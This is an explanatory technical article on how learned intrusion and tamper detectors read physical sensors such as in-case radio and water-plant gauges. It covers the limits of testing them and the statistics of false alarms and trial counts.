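# Verifying and testing learned intrusion detectors that read real-world sensors

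## How a learned detector turns sensor readings into alarms

An intrusion detector monitors a protected place or machine and raises an alarm when someone breaks in or tampers with it. The simplest kind is a switch. When someone opens the lid of a payment terminal, for example, a contact breaks and the terminal erases its secret keys. A learned detector replaces the switch with a model fitted to data. It takes readings from physical sensors, such as radio antennas inside a server case or level gauges in a water plant, and outputs either "alarm" or "no alarm". Engineers use such models where no single reading separates an intrusion from ordinary operation. For example, a chip can run hot because someone has removed its heat sink or because it is under heavy load on a summer afternoon.

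It is hard to know how far to trust a learned detector's output, because nobody wrote down the rule it applies. Its owner can gain confidence in it mainly by testing it on many examples or by proving mathematically that its output is acceptable for every input in a set. Both methods depend on the steps that lead from an intruder to an alarm.

### From the event to the reading

Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, write the path as a chain that fits radio, cameras, radar and other sensors alike:

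X → Y → M → f → X̂

A physical event X, such as a person walking through a room, produces a signal Y at the sensor through the physics of the scene. The sensor's electronics turn Y into a measurement M, which is a list of numbers. Software reduces M to features f, which summarise the relevant part of the measurement, and a final function maps the features to an inferred event X̂. In an intrusion detector, that function usually computes a score, a single number that grows as the reading looks more suspicious, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

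Every step after the measurement M uses only M. If an intrusion and a harmless event produce the same measurement, the detector gives both the same answer, however good the software is.

A tamper detector for computers is a good running example because every step it takes can be examined. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) put two antennas inside a closed metal case, one to send a radio signal and the other to receive it. The waves bounce off walls, circuit boards and cables, and the second antenna receives the sum of the echoes. A foreign object in the case changes some of these echoes. The measuring instrument steps through 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz in about a quarter of a second and records how strongly each one gets through. The resulting list of 500 strengths is a fingerprint of the inside of the case. The system stores one list at installation as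 a reference and compares every later list with it.

The comparison would be trivial if an untouched case always gave the same reading, but it doesn't. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), a later study that also tries randomising the radio measurement, models the reading as a sum:

reading = reference + harmless drift + intruder's effect + noise

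Drift covers legitimate changes inside the case, such as fans turning and metal expanding as it warms. Noise comes from the receiver's electronics. The third term is zero when there is no intruder, but drift and noise still make the reading differ from the reference. The detector receives only the total difference, so it has to test whether that difference is larger than drift and noise can explain.

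To measure the difference, Staat and colleagues compare the two lists one frequency at a time. If a is the signal strength now and b the strength in the reference, the distance at that frequency is

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

This is 0 when the strengths are equal, 0.2 when one is double the other, and about 0.8 when one is ten times the other. It approaches 1 as the ratio grows. Strengths at different frequencies can differ by several orders of magnitude, so without the division by a² + b², the weak ones would barely affect the score. The score is the average of d over all frequencies.

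The team then improved the score with a short calibration. They took 300 readings from a running server while varying its workload at random, recorded the largest distance from the reference at each frequency, and discarded the 30% of frequencies that deviated most. This step uses no readings from tampered servers, so a manufacturer would not have to insert needles into every server before shipping it.

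This detector computes a calibrated distance and uses no neural network. Its reference, choice of frequencies and threshold come from data, and the rest is a fixed formula. It is about the simplest detector that still has all the stages of a learned one.

### What the needle tests found

In the 2025 study, the researchers needed an intrusion they could repeat exactly, so they used a metal needle 0.3 mm thick, of the kind an attacker might use to tap a signal on a circuit board. They inserted it at 250 positions and set the threshold at the largest distance they had seen without tampering. The radio detected every insertion when it used 7 GHz of bandwidth, but missed 193 (77.2%) when it used a single 20 MHz band around 4.79 GHz.

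The needle and the threshold rule were the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the measurement. A needle affects the measurement strongly at some frequencies and hardly at all at others. A wide sweep is likely to include some of the strongly affected frequencies, but a 20 MHz band, about the width of an ordinary Wi-Fi channel, may include none.

If the threshold is set to the largest distance found in a set of untampered readings, no reading in that set can raise a false alarm. Later readings could still raise false alarms if drift pushes their distances above the threshold.

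The earlier experiment by Staat and colleagues gives more evidence about stability. For ten days they ran a server under alternating load while a robot lowered a 1 mm needle 40 mm into the case at 117 positions. With a threshold that gave no false alarms over the run, the laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the positions, and the number changed as the readings drifted. A pair of radio chips costing under five dollars each detected it at 90 to 108. The team had mapped the case beforehand and excluded a region that the antennas barely covered. Protecting that region would require more antennas.

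A metal needle does not represent every kind of intrusion, and Staat and colleagues leave other kinds of object to future work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists radio measurement among the options for tamper-responsive enclosures for AI chips, but also notes that the prototype had been tested only with metallic probes.

### Learning from attacks, or from normal operation

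A learned detector can be a classifier or an anomaly detector. A classifier trains on labelled examples of tampered and untampered readings and fits a boundary between them. An anomaly detector trains only on normal readings and raises an alarm when a reading differs too much from them. The radio is closer to an anomaly detector.

In *Machine-Learning-based Side-Channel Attack Detection for FPGA SoCs*, Bauer, Nassar and colleagues built a classifier to detect attackers who try to recover a secret key by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions or power consumption. An attacker removes the fan and heat sink to read the emissions, and inserts a small resistor in the supply line to measure the power. The chip's own temperature and voltage sensors can detect the effects of both changes. The detector runs a known workload for 30 seconds and records how temperature and voltage respond.

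A fixed temperature limit would not have worked, because an untampered board under heavy load in a 46 °C room gave temperatures close to those of a board without its heat sink under no load in a 30 °C room. The team therefore recorded hundreds of combinations of room temperature, fan speed and workload, with and without tampering, and trained several kinds of model on them. The best was a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the features. It classified 98.8% of the test scenarios correctly for the missing heat sink and 90.9% for the resistor.

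Those percentages come from small samples. The resistor test had 22 scenarios, so 90.9% means 20 right and 2 wrong. Accuracy fell to 95.2% and 83% when the tree ran, without retraining, on a board of another type. Nobody had tampered with that board, so every error on it was a false alarm.

A more basic weakness of a classifier is that its training data contain only the attacks somebody thought of. Halak, Hall and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning*, where they design a protective box with light, temperature, pressure and movement sensors. They argue that a classifier with several categories is very likely to force a new kind of attack into one of its existing categories. Separate models of each known behaviour avoid that, but their boundaries overlap, and some readings fit more than one model or none. The paper's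 design runs the separate models first and uses the classifier only to decide those unclear readings.

Industrial plants usually use anomaly detectors because few operators have recordings of real attacks, and staging attacks to get them could damage the plant. The common design uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a much shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. The detector in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) compresses the last ten readings from every sensor in a water facility to 24 numbers. With 51 sensors, the input would be 510 numbers. The network can rebuild the input reasonably well only by exploiting regularities in the training data, such as a tank level that rises when the inlet pump runs. It therefore rebuilds readings that break those regularities poorly.

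The score is the reconstruction error, which is the average of the squared residuals across all sensors. A residual is the difference between what a sensor reports and what the model predicts, which here is the rebuilt value. Suppose three sensors, scaled to run from 0 to 1, report 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90, and the network returns 0.48, 0.22 and 0.89. The mean squared error is 0.0003. Now suppose the first sensor reports 0.80 while the other two stay the same, a combination that never occurred in training, and the network returns 0.55, 0.25 and 0.85. The error is now 0.0225, which is 75 times larger. An unfamiliar combination of readings can raise the error this way even when each reading is within its normal range.

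*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a detector of this type on 82 sensors in a water-distribution test plant in Singapore. The detector was trained on 14 days of normal operation and tested on two days containing 15 attacks. Before anyone tried to hide the attacks, it flagged 68% of the readings taken during attacks and 1% of the normal readings.

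### Where to put the threshold

A detector can miss an intrusion or raise a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of intrusions that raise no alarm. A false alarm is an alarm without an intrusion, and it can be caused by noise, a harmless event or an attacker who triggers it deliberately. The plant detector above had a miss rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, counting individual readings rather than whole attacks. That plant produces a reading every second, so 1% comes to about fourteen minutes of false alarm a day.

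Designers choose the threshold in different ways. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) uses the same rule as the radio, the largest value seen in normal operation, and notes that an extra margin reduces false alarms but may make the detector less sensitive to real failures. *PhaseNet++* (2026), another water-plant detector, uses the 99th percentile of scores on normal data held back from training, and *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* uses the 99.5th. A percentile rule fixes the rate of false alarms in advance. At the 99.5th percentile, one normal window in 200 scores above the threshold.

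*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) has a rule with an explicit dial:

threshold = mean error + λ × standard deviation of the error

The example value of λ is 2.5. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 6 in 1,000 normal readings would exceed that threshold, and reducing that to one in a million would take a λ of about 4.75. Real errors tend to have longer tails than a bell curve, so the true figures would probably be worse. Raising λ would also make the detector miss every intrusion that scores between the old and new thresholds.

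Moving the threshold to reduce one type of error can sharply increase the other. In the 2025 radio study's tests with a fan, one threshold missed only 6.94% of the needle insertions but gave a false-alarm rate of 83.35%, while another gave no false alarms but missed 76.98% of the insertions. Neither threshold makes the detector usable. Reducing both errors requires a larger gap between the scores of tampered and untampered readings. In the radio study, using more bandwidth and discarding the unsteady frequencies each widened that gap.

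### Why most alarms are false

Even when the false-alarm rate is very low, false alarms can far outnumber real ones, because intrusions are rare and checks are frequent. If 10,000 protected devices each run one check a second, together they run 864 million checks a day. With a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per check, they raise about 864 false alarms a day, or about 315,000 a year. If one real intrusion happens in that year and the detector catches it with a single alarm, about one alarm in 315,000 is real.

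At this rate, a single device raises a false alarm about every twelve days. That might be tolerable if the alarm only sends an email, but less so if it triggers a tamper response, an automatic action such as erasing keys or disabling a chip. For the fleet to have only one false alarm a year, alongside its one real alarm, the chance of a false alarm per check would have to be about three in a trillion.

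The calculation treats the checks as independent, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm whatever happens in the others. The average of 864 holds even without independence, as long as the chance per check is right, but the variation from day to day depends on it. If false alarms were independent, they would arrive fairly evenly, and most days would fall within about 60 of the average. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A failed air conditioner warms a whole room of servers at once, and a drift that lasts a minute can set off the same device's alarm sixty times in a row. An operator who groups such bursts has fewer incidents to investigate than the raw count suggests, but some days will bring far more alarms than average.

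Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the general argument for computer networks. Let p be the share of events that belong to an intrusion, t the share of those that raise an alarm, and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions, so p is 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate f of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of alarms are real. If detection drops to 70%, the share is still 58%. But if f rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2% even with perfect detection. When p is tiny, the share of real alarms depends mostly on f, which is why Axelsson called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor.

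Published test results can hide how many alarms would be false in a working plant, because attacks are much more common in test data. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that anomalies make up 12% and 6% of the test readings in the two water-plant data sets that researchers use most. On the data set with 6%, 77% of the alarms from the detector that Erba and colleagues examined were correct. If that detector kept both its error rates in a plant where one reading in 100,000 falls within an attack, only about one alarm in 1,500 would be real.

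Ordinary burglar alarms behave much the same way. CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false* reports nearly 9,100 alarm calls in 2023, of which 39 led to a police report and six involved a real alarm, a break-in under way or a suspect nearby. KERA News' *False alarms on Fort Worth security systems stretch police resources* (2024) reports that Fort Worth police answered more than 10,600 calls in half a year, and fewer than 2% produced a report. In computer security, *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working security centre that had 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Nearly half of the alerts there correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason, so a more accurate sensor would not have removed them.

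### Where an attacker can act

The errors described so far come from noise, drift and chance. An attacker can also cause errors by interfering with the chain at any of four points: the physical scene, the sensor, the data link or the training data.

An attacker can alter the physical scene that the sensor measures. Kortz and colleagues used a panel of electronically switched reflectors to imitate the radio echoes of recorded human activities in a room where those activities were not taking place. In one of their settings, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings identified the intended activity 58% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This was wireless sensing in an open room, and a closed metal case is a harder target. Still, the result is relevant to Staat and colleagues' argument for their radio, that nobody can practically compute how to rearrange a case to cancel out an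 intrusion. Kortz and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the mapping they needed from measurements, instead of computing it exactly.

The sensor itself may be compromised. *SenTrojan* (2026) examines malicious changes to a sensor's analog circuitry. These changes are hard to find in routine tests because they stay dormant until a physical signal outside the normal range activates them. Bauer and colleagues also distrusted external sensors, so their tamper classifier uses only sensors inside the chip. They reasoned that whoever holds the device controls everything outside the chip.

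Sensor readings reach the detector over a data link. In the water plants that Erba and colleagues model, local controllers collect the readings and send them over a network to a central computer, often with equipment too old to support authentication. An attacker on that network can alter some of the readings in transit to hide an intrusion from the detector. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) addresses the same problem in a classifier that reads activity counters on AI chips to tell whether someone is training a model. The classifier is 98.2% accurate, but only if the counters are genuine, so the design requires a protected path for reading them and a cryptographic signature on the data in transit. It also requires a check that nobody has swapped the classifier for a more permissive one.

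Attackers can tamper with the training data before the detector runs. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, several water facilities train a detector together, and the experiments include participants who submit corrupted contributions. The radio has a small version of this problem. If a needle is already in the case when the system records its reference, the system treats the needle as normal.

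## Why the possible situations cannot all be listed and tested

A finer version of the radio sweep might record one signal strength for every megahertz between 2 and 9 GHz, or 7,000 numbers in all. If the instrument stores each number in 8 bits, one measurement takes 56,000 bits and has 2^56,000 possible values, a count with 16,858 digits. Nobody will ever test a detector on all of those values.

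A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make a program impossible to verify. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and programmers trust it without trying them all. Nearly all of the 2^56,000 possible measurements are random noise that no server case would produce, and a mathematical proof can sometimes cover a huge set of inputs at once. The value of testing depends on how much a result on one input reveals about the untested inputs.

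### Grouping inputs that ought to behave alike

Software testers divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups they expect the program to treat alike, and try a few inputs from each. For a program that shuts down a chip above 85 °C, a tester might try 20, 84.9, 85, 85.1 and 120 °C. The code sends every temperature above 85 down the same branch, so a correct result at 120 is good evidence that the program also handles 110 correctly.

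The branches of a learned detector are fitted to data rather than written by a programmer. An engineer can read them off a small decision tree, like the one Bauer and colleagues used. In a neural network, the boundary between "alarm" and "no alarm" depends on thousands of fitted weights, and two readings that an engineer would put in the same class can fall on opposite sides of it.

*A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from a gas pipeline data set. The data set describes three attacks in the same way, as random false pressure values, so a tester would naturally treat them as one class. But two of the attacks send absurd values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10^31, while the third mostly sends values within the normal range, such as 7.52. When the researchers left out one attack at a time from the training data, three different classifiers still caught the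 absurd values but missed many more of the plausible ones. A tester could easily split the class after seeing this result, but it is hard to know beforehand which differences matter to the model.

### Combinations of operating conditions

Suppose engineers identify ten conditions that affect a reading, such as room temperature, fan speed and workload, and choose four levels for each. That gives 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Bauer and colleagues' tamper classifier needs 30 seconds per check, so checking every combination once would take 364 days, even if changing the conditions took no time. Repeating this for 250 needle positions would take about 250 years.

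Combinatorial testing replaces the full list with a much shorter one in which every combination of settings for any two conditions appears at least once. Ten conditions with four settings each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so there are 720 to cover. Each test sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 combinations. At least 16 tests are needed, because each test covers only one of a pair's 16 combinations. Ordinary tools find lists of around 30 tests, which would take a quarter of an hour at the same speed.

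The method has worked well in ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failures in several kinds of program and found that one or two conditions could trigger most of them, and that none needed more than six.

Pairwise tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a hot room, a failing fan and a heavy load. Ten conditions with four levels each have 7,680 three-way settings, and 30 tests can cover at most 3,600 of them, less than half. For four-way settings, the limit is about 12%.

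A fault in ordinary code that depends on two settings usually appears whenever those settings occur together, so one test is enough to reveal it. But a learned detector may combine all ten conditions into one score, so the effect of any two can depend on the other eight. A pair of settings can then pass its one test and fail when the other conditions change. The four levels are also only samples from a continuous range, and correct results at 20 °C and 30 °C don't guarantee a correct result at 25 °C.

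### Sensor faults and generated attacks

Safety engineers have long listed faults using a method called failure mode and effects analysis. They write down how each component can fail and trace what would follow. A level gauge, for example, can freeze at one value, drift, jump, become noisy, report late or stop reporting. Six failure modes for each of 51 sensors make 306 single faults, which a team could test. But two sensors can fail at once in 45,900 ways, even under a single set of operating conditions.

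A list of possible situations is most useful for accidents, because physics limits how a gauge can break. An intruder who can alter the readings is not limited in this way and can send a sequence that no broken gauge would produce.

Simulation and automatic generation make individual tests much easier to produce and run. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) contrasts 36 attacks designed by hand with 117,960 that a program generated from attack patterns. That is over 3,000 times as many attacks, but protection does not increase in proportion, because a generator only varies the patterns it has and a simulator contains only the physics that its makers put in. For example, a simulated water plant will never have a leaking valve if its model has no equation for one.

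### Neuron coverage

Testers can also measure how much of a program their tests exercise. For ordinary software, they count the lines of code that ran. This hardly works for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same lines with different numbers.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead of code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen level on at least one test. The team showed that a handful of inputs could run all the code while leaving most neurons inactive. They also searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage and made similar networks disagree, and found thousands of errors. This supports the search as a whole, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests will find.

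Later studies tested that prediction, and most of the evidence is against it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests to increase coverage. Those tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and skewed the networks' outputs towards a few answers. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared 100 networks and found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2023) found that the diversity of the test inputs indicated fault finding better than coverage did.

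These experiments used mainly image classifiers, so the figures may not apply to water gauges, but the likely reason for the weak link does. Coverage records that each neuron was active at some point, while the output depends on which neurons are active together, and 100 neurons allow up to 2^100 on-off patterns. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the detector works, though low coverage is a reasonable sign that the tests are too uniform.

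### Intrusions that are not on the list

A test programme can omit a known condition, perhaps because the laboratory could not heat a room to 46 °C. More time or money fixes that. A programme can also test a fault and a condition separately but never together. For example, a team might try needles in a case with the fan off, and run the fan in an untouched case, but never insert a needle while the fan runs. Combinatorial testing reduces omissions of this kind. But an intruder may use a method that nobody listed, and then the team can complete every test without learning anything about that method. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, see the same difficulty with harmless inputs: "we cannot imagine all future naturally occurring inputs".

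Anomaly detectors need no examples of attacks, because they train only on normal operation and treat everything else as anomalous. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) argues that machine learning is better suited to recognising more of what it has already seen, as a spam filter does after training on both spam and ordinary mail. Treating everything unfamiliar as anomalous is justified in a closed world, where the training data contain every kind of normal activity. On a real computer network, new and harmless activity appears all the time, so an unfamiliar event is often not an attack. The paper does not reject machine learning for intrusion detection, but advises keeping the task narrow and being clear about which attacks the detector is meant to find.

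There are reasons to expect better results elsewhere. Kus and colleagues point out that industrial machines, unlike those on an office network, exchange readings at fixed intervals and in predictable patterns. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that attacks, at least, such as a flood of requests, look much the same on every network.

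Theorists have studied when any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their usual standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Given enough training examples, the learner must, with high probability, come close to the best available detector for every problem in a stated family. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) builds on a 2022 paper and gives a condition that every learnable problem must meet. It uses this condition to prove that detection is impossible to learn in several settings.

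Suppose that 10% of a plant's normal readings fall in some region R, and that the owner gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight. If 90% of intrusion readings would fall in R, the detector should raise an alarm there, because this lowers the miss rate by 90 percentage points and raises the false-alarm rate by only 10. If only 1% would fall in R, it should not raise an alarm there. The normal readings are identical in both cases, so an anomaly detector trained on them must treat R the same way in both. It will therefore be wrong in one of them, and more normal data would not help.

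The difficulty disappears if no intrusion ever produces a reading in R, and Fang and colleagues say that the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in some practical cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker standard that lets the amount of training data depend on the problem, rather than requiring one amount that suffices for every problem in the family. Under this standard, several of the negative results become positive. But a plant owner doesn't know which problem the plant presents, and so may not know when the data are sufficient.

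### Withholding attacks from training

The theory does not establish how well real detectors perform. The direct way to find out is to leave some attacks out of the training data and then test the detectors on them. Kus and colleagues did this with three published classifiers: a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a support vector machine (which fits a dividing surface between classes) and a recurrent neural network. They used pipeline data containing 274,628 network packets, which carry pressure readings and commands to a pump and a valve. About 22% of the packets belong to attacks, which span 35 types in seven categories.

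The usual test splits such data at random, so every type of attack appears in both the training and the test set. The team instead removed one category of attack at a time from the training data. The random forest caught 97.8% of the packets that maliciously changed control parameters when it had trained on that category, and 2.2% when it had not. The neural network's detection rate for malicious commands that changed the state of devices fell from 90.3% to 6.3%.

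The random forest and the neural network still caught practically all the packets in only one category, the misuse of function codes, which are the numbers that specify which operation a device should perform. The support vector machine caught only 54.1% of these packets. The attacks in this category use codes that never occur in normal operation, as do some scanning attacks that had stayed in the training data.

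A second experiment suggests that this kind of overlap explains most of the successes. A random forest trained on only the simpler category of false pressure readings caught 55.0% of the packets in the more complex category. Adding the other five categories to the training data, so that only the complex one was left out, raised this to only 55.8%.

The experiment covers one pipeline and three classifiers, all trained on attacks. It shows that such a classifier can work much like a list of known attacks, even when its makers present it as an anomaly detector. A detector trained only on normal data doesn't depend on known attacks in this way, but Kus and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such detectors generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms.

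Apruzzese and colleagues changed the data set as well as the attacks. They report F1, a score that combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of intrusions caught, or one minus the miss rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) reports detectors that averaged between 0.83 and 0.999 on attacks from their own data sets. The team then tested them on attacks from all the data sets, and describes the result as a possible collapse from near-perfection to less than 0.5. This happened in 5 of the 24 averages. Detectors trained on botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers, fell from 0.98 to 0.80 on botnets and scored 0.38 on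 floods of traffic. But a different set of detectors scored 0.82 on botnets without having trained on any.

Even these scores are somewhat too high, because for each unfamiliar attack the team used whichever of its specialised detectors did best on a labelled sample of that attack. An operator facing a new attack has no such sample.

A replication on network data shows that label quality also matters. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, notes that one attack campaign can generate thousands of similar records, so a random split puts near-copies in both training and test data. On a popular 2017 data set, the best F1 was 0.997 with a random split and 0.596 when whole campaigns were held out. On a corrected version of the same data, holding out campaigns still gave 0.949. The corrected version keeps only successful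 attacks, which may make them easier to detect, but errors in the original data probably account for much of the drop to 0.596. Detection on another network remained difficult. When the task was only to tell attacks from normal traffic, models trained on the 2017 data reached at most 0.776 on a 2018 data set with largely the same attack tools, and models trained on the 2018 data reached at most 0.459 on the 2017 data.

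### New recordings from physical sensors

Recent work on physical sensors bears directly on the closed-world argument, and has mostly varied the recording rather than the attack. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) scores the residuals of five published detectors with one formula, which gives more weight to a deviation where the residual is normally steady. It sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on normal training data, so about 1% of later normal readings should exceed it. On SWaT, a widely used data set from a water-treatment test plant in Singapore, 78% to 80% of later normal readings exceeded the threshold for four of the detectors, compared with 1.3% for the fifth, which derives explicit models of the process from normal operation.

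The regularity of industrial machines did not make their normal behaviour a closed world for most of these detectors. The study does not identify what had changed in the plant, but all five detectors faced the same change, so the choice of detector matters a great deal.

One remedy is to update the detector's baseline for normal behavior from recent readings, but this can improve or worsen detection. Shi and colleagues measured the effect with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On WADI, the water-distribution data set, updating raised one detector's AUC from 0.450 to 0.785. On SWaT, it reduced another detector's AUC from 0.887 to 0.518. Updating can worsen detection because the recent data treated as normal may include readings from a long attack.

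Differences between recordings can also make a detector look better than it is. In *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) studied a test system that controls a simulated chemical reactor. The normal data and the attacks came from separate recordings, as in many such data sets. The computer and network data already differed between the two recordings before the first attack began, so a detector could score well by recognising the recording rather than the attacks.

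The team kept each detector's scores for the attacks and changed only the normal data used for comparison, replacing the separate recording with quiet periods from the attack recording. The AUC of the combined computer and network data fell by up to 0.54. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, the largest fall left it at 0.46 or below, no better than guessing. The physical sensors, which had looked weaker, became the best single source. Some of the fall may be due to after-effects of attacks, which the quiet periods can contain. The effect was smaller on HAI, another industrial data set.

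Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, added artificially altered samples to the training data and report 95% accuracy on SWaT attack data that the model had not trained on. This is evidence that a detector can generalise within one plant, but weaker evidence that it can generalise to another plant or to attacks unlike any in the training data.

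### Benchmarks that inflate the scores

Some published scores are high because researchers use point adjustment, a convention that gives a detector credit for every reading in an attack if it flags any one of them. The reasoning is that one alarm may be enough for an operator to respond. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the adjustment raises the same detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

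The effect is strongest for long attacks. If every attack lasts 1,000 seconds, a detector that ignores its sensors and flags 1% of seconds at random has a 99.996% chance (1 − 0.99^1000) of flagging at least one second of a given attack. With attacks in 12% of the data, as in SWaT, its precision after adjustment is about 0.93 and its F1 is about 0.96. Without the adjustment, its F1 is about 0.02.

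*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the scores that researchers have proposed as replacements. None of them rewarded random guessing on many series when the random detector was run only once. But some became easy to inflate when a researcher could run it several times and report the best result. On affiliation-F1, one of these scores, the best of three random runs came within 10% of the best real detector on at least a quarter of the series. Scores based on precision and recall were much harder to inflate this way.

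Stricter scoring also narrows the gap between simple and elaborate models. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), two neural networks each reach an F1 of 0.42 on SWaT, compared with 0.35 for principal component analysis, a much older linear method. On WADI, the linear method scores higher, with 0.33 against 0.29 for both networks. Random guessing gets only 0.08 on SWaT and 0.03 on WADI under this scoring.

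A data set can contain accidental clues about which records are attacks. Campos found that some models were surprisingly good at detecting cross-site scripting, an attack that hides code in web content, although the data set contained no web content. Campos suspects that the models had learned some quirk of how the attacks were simulated, which a real attacker would not reproduce. Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, reports that similar artefacts can degrade classification accuracy by over 90%, and that network benchmarks are less complex than even simple benchmarks in other fields.

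Studies that appear to use the same benchmark may use different data. According to *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025), some studies of WADI use 112 features and others 127, though the data set has 125. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) counts only 15 attack segments in WADI, so detecting or missing one changes the share detected by nearly seven percentage points. Three of the 15 change the readings by less than the normal noise of the process.

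## What a finite number of tests can show

A team that cannot test a detector in every situation can still estimate how often the detector will fail by testing it on a random sample of the situations it will encounter.

Suppose that a detector catches each intrusion with probability p and that the trials are independent. The probability that it catches all of n intrusions is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. For p = 0.9 and 29 trials, this is about 0.047. A detector that catches 90% of intrusions or fewer would therefore get through 29 trials without a miss less than 5% of the time. If a team runs those trials and sees no miss, it can claim a detection probability of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The general rule is

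p^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

When the detection probability p is close to 1, the required number of trials n is about 3 divided by the miss rate, so showing a miss rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many trials.

| Detection probability to support | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

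The last column uses the probability of at most one miss, which is p^n + n(1 − p)p^(n−1). Allowing one miss raises the number of trials required by nearly 60%. The team has to decide in advance how many misses to allow, because extending a planned 29 trials to 46 after seeing a miss gives a poor detector two chances to pass.

By the same reasoning, the 250 needle insertions that the wide-band radio detected support a lower bound of about 98.8% on its detection probability, if those positions are a random sample of all positions. Bauer and colleagues' resistor test, with 20 of 22 scenarios correct, supports a lower bound of only about 74% on accuracy.

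### Official tests of perimeter alarms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies this kind of arithmetic to the alarms around nuclear sites. Its *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) sets a design goal of 90% detection with 95% confidence. The intruder is a person weighing at least 35 kg who walks, runs (about 5 metres a second), jumps, crawls (about 3 centimetres a second) or rolls through the detection zone. For each segment of the perimeter, typically 100 metres or less, testers find the weakest spot and the approach most likely to succeed there. They then make 30 attempts, all of which should raise an alarm.

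If one of the first 30 attempts fails and the testers find nothing wrong with the equipment, they make ten more, and the segment passes if it detects 39 of the 40. The guide's table also accepts 48 out of 50. Both are more lenient than the stated goal. Taken alone, 39 out of 40 gives about 92% confidence that the segment detects at least 90% of intruders, and 48 out of 50 gives about 89%. If testers use the table's three rows one after another, a segment that detects exactly 90% of intruders has about a 14% chance of passing, compared with 4% for the first 30 attempts alone.

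The 30 attempts also mix different movements. If testers divide them equally among five movements, each gets six, and six detections out of six support a detection probability of only 61% for any one movement, such as crawling. The NRC advises testers to try the hardest approach more often, which provides more evidence about that approach. Supporting 90% for each movement would take 29 attempts per movement, or 145 per segment.

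The goal is at most one false alarm a day per zone with no apparent cause, plus one with a known harmless cause. A guard can easily look at a camera image twice a day, but the same rate would make a chip useless if each false alarm erased its keys.

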